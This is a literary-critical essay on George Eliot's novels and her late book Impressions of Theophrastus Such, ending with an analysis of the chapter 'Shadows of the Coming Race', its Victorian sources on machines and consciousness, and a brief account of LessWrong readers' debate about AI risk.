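
Blackwood published *Adam Bede*, Eliot's first novel, in three volumes in February 1859. Adam, a village carpenter, loves Hetty Sorrel, a pretty dairymaid, but the squire's grandson, Arthur Donnithorne, seduces her. Hetty abandons her baby, which dies, and a court sentences her to hang. Eliot's agreement brought her £800 in two payments, and the book sold so well that Blackwood promised another £800, which she received in January 1860. She wrote that neither she nor Blackwood had "calculated on half such a success".

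In chapter 17 the narrator stops the story to defend the rector, Mr Irwine. Arthur has just come to breakfast meaning to confess his feelings for Hetty but has lost his nerve, and Irwine was too polite to press him. An imaginary reader complains that a clergyman should have given better advice. The narrator replies that a novelist could easily invent a better clergyman, but that the aim here is to show "men and things as they have mirrored themselves in my mind". The narrator admits that the mirror is doubtless defective, but says a writer can still describe the reflection as carefully as a witness on oath.

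The narrator then defends plain subjects by pointing to the people readers have to live with, who are mostly neither handsome nor wise and need patience and love as they are. A novelist who fills a book with finer people may leave readers colder towards their real neighbours. The narrator praises Dutch paintings of an old woman eating her dinner alone or a clumsy village wedding, and imagines a critic who objects to such ugly people. The narrator's answer is that ugly people marry and their children kiss them, so affection doesn't depend on beauty. Artists may paint angels and Madonnas, as long as no theory of beauty excludes old women scraping carrots. If artists leave such people out, philosophers and preachers may forget them too, and build theories that fit only heroes and villains.

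Chapter 17 of *Adam Bede* improves on the Riehl essay of 1856 because Eliot concedes that every picture passes through somebody's mind. She asks writers to be honest about what they see, which they can promise, rather than to write from no point of view. In the same chapter Adam, now old, compares Irwine with his successor, Mr Ryde, who preached sounder doctrine but quarrelled with his parishioners. Adam concludes that feelings, more than "notions", make people do right.

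The rest of the novel does not always meet this standard. Adam and the Methodist preacher Dinah Morris, who comforts Hetty in prison, are close to the ideal figures that the narrator declined to invent, and Arthur gallops up with a last-minute reprieve. The principle is hardest to apply to Hetty, who is vain and not very bright, but it works best in the chapters that follow her as she wanders through the Midlands, pregnant and alone.

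### From *The Mill on the Floss* to *Felix Holt*

Maggie Tulliver, the clever heroine of *The Mill on the Floss* (1860), cannot reconcile her desires with loyalty to her family, and drowns with the brother who had disowned her. Blackwood first offered £3,000 to serialise the novel and hold the copyright for four years. It came out in three volumes instead, for which he proposed £2,000 on the first 4,000 copies. In *Silas Marner* (1861), a single volume, a lonely weaver loses his gold and finds a reason to live when he brings up an abandoned child.

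Eliot left Blackwood to publish *Romola* (1862–63), set in the Florence of the friar Savonarola. George Smith offered £10,000 for the entire copyright, and Lewes recorded in his journal that she was reluctant to accept because she thought the book would not be worth that much. She took £7,000 for serial publication in Smith's *Cornhill Magazine* and kept the right to include the novel in a collected edition after six years. She told Blackwood only after she accepted. He took her back for *Felix Holt, the Radical* (1866), a three-volume novel about an election after the Reform Act of 1832, and paid £5,000 for five years' copyright. It sold less than he expected.

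### *Middlemarch* (1871–72)

*Middlemarch* grew too long for the usual three volumes. In May 1871 Lewes proposed to Blackwood that they follow the example of Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables* and issue the novel in eight parts at five shillings each, two months apart, so that people would buy it instead of borrowing it from a library. In August he offered a choice between £6,000 for four years' English rights and a royalty of two shillings on each part sold. They settled on the royalty. Lewes hoped to sell 10,000 copies, but by July 1872 the first part had sold 5,584 and the next three about 4,600 each. Blackwood had printed some 46,500 parts by December. Even if all of them had sold, the royalty would have come to about £4,650, so it could exceed £6,000 only through later, cheaper editions.

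*Middlemarch* follows several people in a Midlands town around 1830. Dorothea Brooke marries an elderly scholar, Edward Casaubon, hoping to share in a great work he will never finish. Tertius Lydgate, an ambitious young doctor, marries Rosamond Vincy, a manufacturer's daughter, who expects him to give her a more elegant life than he can afford.

Eliot explains egoism, the habit of seeing the world as arranged around oneself, through a pier-glass, a tall mirror that hung between windows. A housemaid's polishing leaves tiny scratches on it in every direction. When someone holds a candle to the glass, the scratches seem to form neat circles around the flame, because the light picks out only those at the right angle. The narrator says that the scratches are events and the candle is anyone's egoism, for instance Rosamond's. Her brother has caught typhoid fever, and the Vincys have called in Lydgate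 because the family doctor misjudged the illness. It looks to Rosamond as if Providence arranged all this to bring Lydgate to her.

Rosamond is right that her brother's illness brought Lydgate to the house, but she mistakes her own interest in these events for their purpose. Other people can correct such a mistake only by becoming real to her, each with their own point of view. Dorothea begins to learn that Casaubon has, in the narrator's phrase, "an equivalent centre of self". The critic J. Hillis Miller objected in 1975 that the same limit applies to the narrator, since the novel's own order depends on a point of view. Eliot's shifts between characters partly meet this objection. In one chapter, the narrator begins with Dorothea, breaks off to ask why hers should be the only point of view, and turns to Casaubon.

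Lydgate's egoism is harder to see, because he thinks of himself as independent. In chapter 18 he must help choose a salaried chaplain for the infirmary. Camden Farebrother, a clever and kindly vicar, has done the work unpaid, and needs the £40 a year to help support his mother, aunt and sister. The banker Bulstrode, who controls the new fever hospital where Lydgate hopes to do his research, wants Walter Tyke, a strict evangelical.

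Lydgate likes Farebrother, and likes him more when Farebrother warns him not to offend Bulstrode for his sake. But Farebrother plays cards for money, which Lydgate, who has never been short of it, finds contemptible. Then it occurs to him that the salary might free Farebrother from needing to win. Lydgate does not want to lose the hospital, but he also does not want to cast a vote that so obviously suits him, because people will say he is currying favour. Yet voting against Tyke merely to avoid such talk would let the town decide for him. Eliot calls all this "the hampering threadlike pressure of small social conditions". None of these pressures would be enough to constrain him alone, and he goes to the meeting hoping that something in the discussion will spare him the choice.

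Lydgate arrives late and finds the votes equal. A rival doctor, Wrench, remarks that everyone knows how he will vote, and explains when challenged that people expect him to side with Bulstrode. Lydgate says that this won't stop him, and writes down "Tyke". The taunt makes the convenient vote easier, because it lets him feel that he is defying the room while he does what Bulstrode wants. He is never sure that Tyke was the worse candidate, but he knows that without the indirect pressures he would have chosen Farebrother. Much later he accepts a £1,000 loan from Bulstrode just before a man who could ruin Bulstrode dies in suspicious circumstances. Lydgate again cannot tell whether he would have asked more questions if he had owed nothing, and this time the doubt ruins his reputation.

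Reviewers generally admired *Middlemarch*, though some found it gloomy. In 1873 Henry James called it "a treasure-house of details" but "an indifferent whole". The chaplaincy vote is a fair test of his complaint, because it looks like a detail when it happens and its importance becomes clear only hundreds of pages later. Eliot's reputation declined after her death, but Virginia Woolf helped revive it in 1919 by calling *Middlemarch* one of the few English novels "written for grown-up people".

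### *Daniel Deronda* (1876)

*Daniel Deronda*, Eliot's last novel, came out in eight monthly parts from February 1876, again for a royalty. Blackwood's account of January 1877 lists £1,555 6s. on the separate parts. The novel has two plots. In one, Gwendolen Harleth, a spoiled and witty young woman whose family has lost its money, marries the rich Henleigh Grandcourt after promising his former mistress that she would not. He sets out to break her will. When he falls from a boat, she hesitates to throw him a rope, and he drowns. In the other, Daniel Deronda, an English gentleman's ward, does not know who his parents are. He saves a Jewish singer, Mirah, from drowning herself, and through her meets Mordecai, a dying scholar who dreams of a Jewish nation in Palestine. Deronda then learns that he was born a Jew. He marries Mirah and leaves for the East to carry on Mordecai's work. The plots are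 connected through Gwendolen, who relies on Deronda as a kind of confessor.

In 1848 Evans had told a friend that everything specifically Jewish was "of a low grade". She later took Hebrew lessons from the scholar Emanuel Deutsch, read widely in Jewish history and came to see English contempt for Jews as ignorant and ungrateful. Many Jewish readers welcomed *Daniel Deronda*, and David Kaufmann, a scholar in Budapest, wrote a study praising it. In the novel, Deronda's mother makes a powerful case against his choice. A great singer, she gave him away so that he would escape the Judaism her father had forced on her, and she does not repent. Evans gives almost no attention, however, to the people already living in Palestine, as Edward Said complained in 1979.

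In *The Great Tradition* (1948), the Cambridge critic F. R. Leavis ranked the Gwendolen chapters of *Daniel Deronda* with the best of English fiction and proposed publishing them separately as *Gwendolen Harleth*. He thought Eliot had used Deronda and Mordecai to indulge her own longing for a noble cause, and that this had weakened her prose. Eliot's own principles lend his criticism some support, since Mordecai is at least as idealised as the heroic peasants she had objected to in the Riehl essay. She does include less idealised Jewish characters, such as a shrewd, affectionate family of pawnbrokers and Mirah's thieving father, but she does not build the plot around them.

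Leavis's proposal to remove the Jewish plot is less convincing than his view that the other half of the novel is better written. Eliot had already complained of readers who cut the book up and talked only of Gwendolen, and said that she "meant everything in the book to be related to everything else". The ending, which needs both halves, supports her. Gwendolen has assumed that Deronda's life has a place in it for her. When he tells her about his people and his plans, she finds herself, for the first time, "dislodged from her supremacy in her own world". Without the Jewish plot, Deronda would have nothing large enough to leave her for, and she would suffer only a disappointment in love. Leavis later conceded that separating the two halves was less simple than he had supposed.

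### Feuerbach and Spinoza in the novels

Critics have long looked in Evans's novels for the ideas of the philosophers she had translated. U. C. Knoepflmacher, in *Religious Humanism and the Victorian Novel* (1965), found Feuerbach's ideas in *Adam Bede*. On the morning of Hetty's trial, a friend brings Adam bread and wine in an upper room and begs him to take some. The scene recalls the Last Supper, but its holiness comes only from one man's kindness to another. Feuerbach's idea of projection appears in *Middlemarch*, when Dorothea looks into Casaubon's mind and sees "every quality she herself brought". She worships him for a greatness that is really her own, much as believers worship God in Feuerbach's account.

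Clare Carlisle, who edited Evans's translation of Spinoza, treats Eliot in *The Marriage Question* (2023) as a philosopher who used fiction and her own life with Lewes to think about what marriage does to two people. She also connects the novels with Spinoza's picture of human beings as dependent on one another and on causes they only partly understand. Lydgate's vote on the chaplaincy fits that picture well. Spinoza held that knowing what is good cannot by itself overcome a passion, which yields only to a stronger feeling. Lydgate knows whom he prefers and even sees what is influencing him, but a moment's anger still decides his vote.

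This resemblance does not prove that Eliot took the scene from Spinoza. She could have learned that actions have causes from Bray, Comte or Lewes, and that pride makes people foolish from almost anyone. She also distrusted fiction that illustrates a theory. In 1866 she told the positivist Frederic Harrison that if art lapses "from the picture to the diagram" it becomes the most offensive kind of teaching. Ten years later she described her books as "experiments in life" and said she hardly dared adopt a formula until it took shape in a human figure. An author's account of her methods isn't proof of what her books contain, but the novels also contradict the philosophers on important points.

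Spinoza thought pity bad in itself for anyone who lives by reason, and denied that repentance is a virtue, though he allowed that it does more good than harm among ordinary people. But Eliot wanted her fiction to arouse pity, and called one of her first stories "Janet's Repentance". Feuerbach, in a chapter that Evans translated, calls egoism the principle of the Jewish religion. In *Daniel Deronda*, however, the egoists are mostly English gentry, and a Jewish inheritance gives the hero something to live for besides himself.

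## Impressions of Theophrastus Such and its chapter on machines

George Eliot's *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* has eighteen chapters and no plot. Most of the chapters are character sketches, short portraits of a human type, a form that goes back to the Greek writer Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle. The narrator, also called Theophrastus, is a lonely London bachelor with awkward feet and indistinct speech. His only published book, a humorous romance, failed, though he hears that readers enjoy the Cherokee translation. Unlike the narrator of *Middlemarch*, who can enter any character's mind, he has to guess what other people think, and he suspects that they are laughing at him.

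In the opening chapter, "Looking Inward", the narrator explains what entitles him to write about other people's follies. As a boy he was proud of his hornpipe dancing, and he now sees how funny his solemn face and ridiculous legs must have looked. "What sort of hornpipe am I dancing now?" he asks. He thinks he can recognise a weakness in others only because he shares it, and that watching them is his best way of finding out his own. For a time he consoled himself for being neglected by supposing that it had made him wiser than his successful friends, but then he realised that this was vanity too. Unlike the narrator of *Middlemarch*, who describes everyone's egoism from outside, Theophrastus has to allow for his own.

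His subjects rarely do the same. Hinze, the "too deferential man", murmurs with wonder at everybody's remarks. People suspect him of wanting something, but Theophrastus thinks he has merely fallen into a habit, since few people act from a clear purpose. Ganymede, a former prodigy, still thinks of himself as surprisingly young when he is stout and middle-aged. Merman, an amateur scholar, finds a mistake in the work of the great Grampus. The other experts, most of them named after whales, ridicule him until he is ruined, and Grampus later takes over his idea.

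### Three of the essays

"Debasing the Moral Currency" is about theatrical burlesques, in which Socrates made cockney puns as he died and Ophelia appeared in tights. Theophrastus objects to parents who let their children see burlesques before the children have learned to love the originals. He thinks a society depends on its noble images as it does on its coinage, and that burlesque lowers their value. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay mainly about the chapter on machines, Small (2020) finds Eliot more willing than Theophrastus to accept that later ages will remake what they inherit. Socrates supports her view, since his reputation survived Aristophanes's mockery on the Athenian stage. But the Athenians knew the real man, and Theophrastus is worried about children who first meet Socrates as a joke.

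In "Moral Swindlers", Sir Gavial Mantrap has ruined small investors with fraudulent companies. An acquaintance, Melissa, pities him because his morals are excellent, meaning that he is a good husband and father. Theophrastus complains that this use of the word leaves out fraud, political lying and careless work. He defines morals as the conduct that would follow, in every human relation, from "the fullest knowledge and the fullest sympathy". Eliot had also asked for knowledge and sympathy in the Riehl essay, and both times the standard leaves out justice. Theophrastus is more convincing when he treats bad workmanship as a moral fault, because other people have to live with its effects.

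The final chapter, "The Modern Hep! Hep! Hep!", takes its title from the cry of German mobs who attacked Jews in 1819. It argues that educated English people were inconsistent. They admired the Greeks and Italians for rebuilding their nations out of ancient memories, and praised Byron for helping the Greeks. Nobody thought that Greek dishonesty, ancient or modern, cancelled the Greeks' claim. Yet many of the same people despised Jews for their faults and saw nothing noble in their national memory. Eliot had defended that memory in *Daniel Deronda*, and here she defends it without an idealised hero. Her comparison works well against prejudice but less well as a case for a Jewish state, because most Greeks and Italians already lived in the countries they wanted to govern. Small also finds in the essay an argument against merging all peoples into one universal culture. She notices that Theophrastus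 has practically disappeared by this point, and that Eliot seems to be speaking for herself.

### Publication, reception and Eliot's death

Lewes sent the manuscript, or at least its first part, to Blackwood on 21 November 1878. This was his last act as Eliot's agent, and he died nine days later. Eliot then lost confidence in the book. In March 1879 she told Blackwood that she was dissatisfied with it and proposed to suppress it until she could rework it. She also suggested that the title page say "Edited by George Eliot". Ashton (1995), reviewing two new editions of the book, compares this idea with Thomas Carlyle's *Sartor Resartus*, where a sceptical editor presents the opinions of a rhapsodic professor. Blackwood persuaded Eliot to go ahead, and the book came out in May under her usual name.

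*Impressions of Theophrastus Such* sold respectably but disappointed many readers. The *Spectator*'s *George Eliot's New Book*, of 7 June, praised individual passages, especially one on the Midland landscape, but found the style laboured and the bachelor narrator "very superfluous". The *Athenaeum* disliked Eliot's "unsympathy with her own puppets", a serious charge against a writer who had made sympathy the purpose of art. Ashton finds the book "sometimes downright tedious" and suggests that Eliot's characters need room to affect one another. Hinze, for example, never meets anyone who might change him, as Rosamond changes Lydgate in *Middlemarch*.

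Bodenheimer (2016) writes in *George Eliot's Last Stand* that recent critics have tried to show that Theophrastus is a fictional character whose failings are the book's real subject. This reading matters a good deal for the chapter on machines, in which he loses patience with the human race, but it does not help much with the last essay, where he hardly appears.

Eliot spent much of 1879 preparing the unfinished volumes of Lewes's *Problems of Life and Mind* for the press. She married John Walter Cross, a banker and friend twenty years younger, on 6 May 1880 and died on 22 December, aged sixty-one. Cross's *Life*, his biography of her, ends on that day.

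### The argument of "Shadows of the Coming Race"

"Shadows of the Coming Race", the seventeenth chapter, is a quarrel between Theophrastus and his friend Trost, whose name is German for "consolation". Trost likes to say that machines will soon do all the degrading work. Theophrastus wonders what will become of people unfit for anything higher. At the Bank of England he has seen a machine that weighs each gold sovereign in a fraction of a second and drops it to the right or left. He has heard of another that draws correct conclusions. He asks whether steel creatures will replace humanity.

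Trost replies that machines are extensions of the human body, like stronger limbs or finer fingertips. People build them, feed them and interpret what they record, so "When we cease, they cease." He adds that machines will free people's minds. If someone could clear all of London's refuse by pressing a brass button, he says, many others could contemplate the stars and the hidden causes of epic poetry.

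Trost describes the machines of 1879 correctly, since even the coin-weigher needs somebody to bring it coins. But machines might need people and still replace them as masters. The novelist Samuel Butler had imagined this in 1863 in a letter to a newspaper, "Darwin Among the Machines", where people go on feeding and repairing machines that keep them much as people keep horses and dogs. Trost also doesn't say who will feed the scavengers when nobody needs to pay them.

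Theophrastus starts his answer from Trost's claim that better machines need less tending. If this continues, he says, they may come to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. The trend need not go that far, since machines could need less and less attention but always need some. He rightly says that inventions have effects their inventors don't foresee, so it would be rash to rule such machines out. But he then challenges Trost to show why they should not appear, when he should be supporting his own prediction.

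He also makes reproduction look harder than it is by imagining a single machine dividing or budding like a simple animal. Victorian factories already used machines to make parts for other machines. Butler had used this fact in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he compared a complicated machine to a city and asked how many machines had not been made by other machines.

In Theophrastus's account, humanity starts to decline well before the machines can reproduce. Most people have nothing to do, grow pale and pulpy, and produce a few sickly children. The clever ones wear out their nerves trying to follow what the machines discover. The physical decline was a less fanciful idea in 1879 than it is now, because many naturalists of the time, including Darwin, believed that children could inherit the effects of disuse. Even so, the English upper classes had lived on other people's work for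 centuries without declining in this way. The fate of the clever is a better reply to Trost, who had promised them endless discoveries to enjoy. If machines discover things faster than anyone can understand them, that promise is worth little, though people could still stop trying to keep up before the strain killed them.

Natural selection then wipes people out. But two kinds of creature can coexist if they don't need the same things, and Theophrastus never says what people and machines would compete for. He calls himself "a reflective and experienced carp" who can easily imagine a higher being taking his place, but carp survived the arrival of human beings. His case would be stronger if he named something both sides needed, such as land or coal. Small criticizes him for jumping from processes nobody can predict to the claim that selection "must" drive people out.

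### Consciousness as a by-product

The machines that remain are blind and deaf, but carry out changes as intricate as those of human language, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Theophrastus imagines them holding a parliament, where one honourable instrument discharges a current at another, without animosity, and so adjusts the government's spending plans. He thinks such a debate would lack nothing, because consciousness is "an idle parasite on the grand sequence of things".

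This premise came from a controversy of the 1870s. In 1874 the biologist Thomas Huxley argued that animals, including humans, are conscious automata. A frog with its spinal cord severed from its brain will still wipe acid off its skin, so a movement can look purposeful without a conscious purpose. Huxley concluded that feelings accompany the work of the nervous system without driving it, as a steam whistle accompanies the work of a locomotive's engine.

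*The Poetry of Conscious Automatism* (2024) examines "Shadows" alongside Huxley's essay and Lewes's *The Physical Basis of Mind* (1877). Lewes disagreed with Huxley. He took mind and body to be two aspects of one organism, so he thought it made no sense to call either a by-product of the other. Eliot therefore knew a serious argument against the premise she gave to Theophrastus.

The frog is weak evidence about human beings, since wiping off acid is much simpler than making a speech. But even if Huxley was right, his theory does not support Theophrastus's vision of a planet of machines without consciousness. On Huxley's theory, the brain produces consciousness as regularly as the engine produces the whistle. A machine that could do everything a brain does might produce it too, whether or not it was any use. Theophrastus would need to show that only living tissue can produce feeling, which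 he never tries to do.

He also contradicts himself about what consciousness does. He compares it to a fowl tied upside down to a horseman's saddle, screeching all the way. A fowl adds weight and may frighten the horse. If consciousness holds people back in this way, it has effects, but if it has none, natural selection cannot work against people for having it. The American psychologist William James raised a related difficulty in 1879, when he asked why harmful things should generally hurt if pain makes no difference to what an animal does.

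Theophrastus could drop the comparison to a fowl and say that the machines win because they are stronger, and that consciousness disappears because the losers happened to have it. This would be consistent, and more disturbing than what he says. He calls the removal of "screaming consciousnesses" an immense advantage, but on his own account nobody would be left to benefit from it.

At the end Trost demands to know whose premises these are. Theophrastus replies that they belong to neither of them but float about in the air like germs, and that "Nobody really holds them." He compares them to walking on one's head for a show, and real belief to running away from an explosion. People who call feelings useless do still take trouble to avoid pain, which shows that the theory has little effect on how they live. The theory could still be true, since Huxley could answer that their nervous systems would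 make them avoid injury anyway.

### Machines, Bulwer-Lytton and Butler

Some of the machines in "Shadows" were already familiar. Small traces the coin-weigher to a design by William Cotton that Napier & Son had been developing since 1842, and says it was in regular use from 1866. *George Eliot among the Machines* (2024) identifies the machine for drawing conclusions as the "Logical Piano" of the economist William Stanley Jevons. It also connects the chapter with the self-recording instruments Eliot saw on visits to physiological laboratories.

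The Computer History Museum's *Logical Piano Lessons* explains that Jevons's invention, a box with a keyboard, mechanically solved the problems its user entered. Theophrastus expects somebody to improve it into "an automaton for finding true premises". The joke also applies to Theophrastus, because when Trost calls his vision absurd, he answers that it is "well argued from the premises", which is all that a logical piano could achieve.

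The chapter's title comes from *The Coming Race* (1871), a novel by Eliot's friend Edward Bulwer-Lytton. In the novel, a traveller discovers a powerful people living underground who will one day come up and replace humanity. Eliot kept the idea that humanity would be replaced, but made the successors machines.

Butler thought she had taken more than that from him. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, reports his belief that she "cribbed" *Erewhon*, citing his notebooks and a letter of June 1880. His friend Eliza Savage may have suggested this to him in a letter the previous September. Both works have machines that reproduce and people who decay through relying on them. Trost also sees machines as extra limbs, a view Butler had published in 1865.

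The resemblance extends to the authors' attitude toward their arguments. In *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Butler assured Darwin that his own theory of machines was "obviously absurd". He had first developed it for fun and put it into the novel to show how easy it is to be plausible. Theophrastus disowns his argument in much the same spirit.

*Babbage Meets Darwin* considers a deliberate allusion to Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* possible, perhaps likely, but impossible to prove. Eliot could have reached similar ideas through Darwin, Spencer and Lewes. Two differences suggest that she did not simply copy Butler. She leaves out his most useful idea, machines that make other machines, and her machines, unlike his, never threaten to become conscious. She probably knew the novel and adapted its general scheme to the dispute about automata.

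Butler had faced a similar suspicion. *Erewhon* first appeared anonymously, many people took it for Bulwer-Lytton's sequel to *The Coming Race*, and sales fell by 90 per cent when Butler's name came out. He addressed the supposed connection in the preface to the second edition. Eliot had made fun of plagiarists a few chapters before "Shadows", in "The Wasp Credited with the Honeycomb", where a man named Euphorion passes off other people's ideas as his own and thinks it petty to ask whose they were.

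### Whose view is it?

In a 2015 essay on *Impressions*, James Buzard thought that Theophrastus had stopped being ironic by the time he reached the fowl and the horseman. He suggested that perhaps Eliot too wished the horseman would ride faster, towards the end of self-important humanity. Small argues in reply that Buzard overlooks the dialogue form. Theophrastus and Trost both exaggerate and enjoy the fight, and Trost's philosophical scavengers are as ridiculous as anything Theophrastus predicts. In her view, Eliot satirises both men and gives neither any authority.

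Small is right about the satire, but an author can mock two speakers and still share the mood of one. The opening chapter supports her reading better. In it, Theophrastus says he has learned to despise the contempt for mankind that comes from disappointed vanity, and that he watches for signs that his philosophy merely expresses "my own pain and consequent bad temper". In "Shadows" he stops watching for those signs, and admits only at the end that he was voicing "melancholy fancies". Readers who remember his warning have good reason not to take the outburst as Eliot's verdict on humanity.

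Small also argues that Eliot foresaw the debate about intelligent machines better than she foresaw the machines themselves. Small takes her description of the modern debate from the historian Aaron Benanav. In his account, people say that machines are already displacing workers, treat today's limited devices as proof that nearly all work will soon be automatic, and see the result as both a dream and a nightmare. "Shadows" includes all of this, but not the remaining item in Benanav's account, a universal basic income. Small compares Eliot's method with the work of Ernst Kapp, a German philosopher who in 1877 explained tools as projections of human organs. Saying that Eliot "foresaw" the debate gives her a little too much credit, since Butler had published most of these ideas before her, though the idea of an unconscious planet is more her own.

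Readers on LessWrong, a web forum where many members fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity, have found the chapter strikingly modern. In the thread *Shadows Of The Coming Race (1879)*, Trost's sneer that Theophrastus has never understood a delicate machine reminded one commenter of people who say that anyone who has actually trained AI models knows there is no danger.

In a later discussion on the forum, another reader argued that if the core of the fear goes back to 1879, those who think an AI catastrophe likely cannot be relying much on the technical details of modern systems, and must be relying on some broader philosophical view of artificial life. One reply was that Leonardo da Vinci's belief in flying machines does not show that the Wright brothers' confidence had no technical basis. Others said that a simple argument can make a danger worth taking seriously,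 while technical knowledge raises or lowers the estimate, and that the main arguments had never been presented as depending on current systems. The reply about Leonardo is sound, because new reasons can support an old conclusion. "Shadows" is also a poor test, since Theophrastus reaches his conclusion through inherited decay and an idle consciousness, and a modern argument about AI needs neither.
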